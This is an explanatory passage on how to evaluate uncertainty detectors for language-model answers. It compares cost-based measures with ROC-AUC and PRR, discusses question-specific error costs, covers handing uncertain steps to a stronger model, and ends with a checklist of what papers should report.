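| Detector | Stated chance of error in the three groups | Rejected | Errors kept | Total cost |
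|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, calibrated | 4%, 20%, 60% | 500 | 20 | 700 |
| Same ranking, overconfident | 1%, 5%, 30% | 200 | 80 | 1,000 |
| No ranking, calibrated | 20%, 20%, 20% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first two detectors have the same ROC-AUC and the same PRR, but using the overconfident one costs as much as rejecting every answer. A team with labelled answers can avoid this by trying different thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest cost. For the overconfident detector, any threshold between 1% and 5% would reduce the cost to 700. Calibration is therefore essential only if people apply their own costs directly to the stated probabilities.

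Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, argue that researchers should judge a system by the penalties its final decisions incur rather than by areas under curves. They consider AURC's failure to measure calibration a "major flaw", because users need to know how likely an answer is to be wrong when deciding whether to accept it.

The usual reply is that nobody knows the costs. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may not have the same units, as when an error harms a patient and a rejection takes up a doctor's time. Estienne and colleagues accept that the cost of a rejection varies between users, so they average over it. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection is equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 1. If the detector assigns an answer an uncertainty of u, Chow's rule rejects the answer whenever a rejection costs less than u.

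- The rejections add u²/2 to the average cost.
- If the answer is wrong, keeping it the rest of the time adds 1 − u.

Estienne and colleagues scale the result, here by doubling it, so that an answer with an uncertainty of 1 gets a penalty of 1. A right answer then gets a penalty of u² and a wrong one gets 1 + (1 − u)². Averaged over all answers, the penalty is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated chance of error and what happened (1 for wrong, 0 for right). On a fixed set of answers, this version of the new measure therefore ranks detectors in the same order as the Brier score.

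A setting called n controls how likely each rejection cost is assumed to be. The calculation above uses n = 1, while n = 0 gives more weight to low rejection costs, which suits uses where errors are relatively serious. The choice of n can change which uncertainty score does better, so averaging over costs still requires knowing something about them. Estienne and colleagues labelled answers to 455 TriviaQA questions by hand, because the automatic labels were often wrong. On the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole-answer probability was far better than P(True) with n = 0 (a cost of 0.213 against 0.449) but slightly worse with n = 1 (0.121 against 0.117). Only about 29 answers were wrong, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

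Traub and colleagues object to measures like the Brier score because these measures mix ranking with calibration, and because many uncertainty scores aren't probabilities. The objection is fair for an operator who tunes a threshold on labelled answers, and Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures may not suit that case.

### Errors with different costs

Errors can also be more serious on some questions than on others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) used language models to rate how serious an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, where L depends on the question, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). This threshold is 50% for L = 5 and 86% for L = 20, so a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when L = 5 and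 refuse when L = 20.

When some errors do more harm than others, the best order for rejection is no longer the order of error probability. A 5% chance of a wrong drug dose may be worse than a 30% chance of a wrong film title. A detector that accounts for harm may have a lower ROC-AUC, because ROC-AUC counts all errors equally. Replacement PRR can reflect this detector's advantage if we use the harm from each error as its size.

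Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.823 to 0.730, largely because it refused 92% of the questions that had no definite answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. The gap in utility would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal. The main results are also based only on whether each model answered or refused, so they don't measure how well an uncertainty score ranks the answers.

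### Handing over to a stronger model

A system can also pass its uncertain answers to a stronger model. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the detector flags 200, of which 120 are wrong. The final error rate depends on what happens to those 200.

| What happens to the 200 answers | Errors | Answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system declines to answer | 180 | 800 | 22.5% |
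| A perfect expert answers instead | 180 | 1,000 | 18.0% |
| A stronger model fixes 90 errors and makes 4 new ones | 214 | 1,000 | 21.4% |

Retained-answer PRR fits the decision in the first row, and replacement PRR fits the one in the second. When answers are labeled right or wrong, replacement PRR is a rescaled ROC-AUC, so ROC-AUC is the natural choice of the two common measures for the second row's decision.

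For the third row, replacement PRR is exact only if the stronger model is wrong equally often on all questions. Otherwise, the gain in correct answers is the number of errors the stronger model fixes minus the number it introduces. A detector that finds 130 errors in its 200 answers would be worse than this one if the stronger model could fix only half of those errors. The most direct test is to run both models on labelled questions and plot the accuracy of the whole system against the cost of the calls.

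Piatrashyn and colleagues ran such a test on 400 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Qwen3-80B chose each action, and GPT-5.2 took over when the uncertainty score was above a threshold. With perplexity as the score, the pair completed 80.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. The pair made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2 instead of 9,898 and cost about $16 instead of about $45.

Handing over steps at random, with a similar number of calls, completed 77.0% of the tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the stronger model take some of the steps, and choosing those steps by uncertainty score added 3.8 points. This gain is weak evidence on its own, since the standard deviations were 1.1 and 2.6 points, but perplexity also did better than random selection with the other pairs of models.

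Perplexity worked best of the three scores used to decide which steps to hand over, although it had the lowest ROC-AUC and PRR. The differences between the scores were small, so this may be partly luck. There are also good reasons the measures might not predict task success. The PRR covers rejection rates from 0 to 50%, while the system handed over only about 15% of its steps. The labels came from GPT-5.2's judgement of single steps, not from whether the task succeeded. And replacing one action changes all the steps after it.

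This last effect also kept the number of calls below the target. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the thresholds for an average of five calls per task, using runs in which the small model worked alone, but the actual averages were between 2.9 and 3.7.

### What a paper should state

Ye and colleagues provide much of what readers need to interpret their results. They estimate the standard error of each ROC-AUC from 1,000 bootstrap samples, plot accuracy against rejection rate, and include answer length as a baseline in case the labels favour short answers. They leave out function calls that Python couldn't read (3.4% of outputs on average). They checked that including these calls barely changed the ranking of the detectors.

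Papers that report ROC-AUC or PRR should state the following.

- **Form of PRR:** whether the calculation replaces rejected answers or drops them, the range of rejection rates, the endpoint of the curve and the random baseline.
- **Error rates:** the number of right and wrong answers on each task, for each language model.
- **Answers:** whether all detectors scored the same answers, and which outputs the researchers left out.
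- **Ties:** how the calculation treats them, and how many answers share the most confident score.
- **Labels:** who or what judged the answers, any cut-off on a graded score, and how often the labels agreed with people on a sample.
- **Intervals:** a confidence interval for each score and for the difference between the main detectors, from resampling the questions.
- **Tasks:** the result on each task, the unweighted average and the pooled score, with the mixture of tasks behind it.
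- **Thresholds:** the error rate at one or two stated coverages, or the coverage at a stated error limit. If the threshold came from other data, the paper should give the coverage and error rate that it actually produced on the test set.
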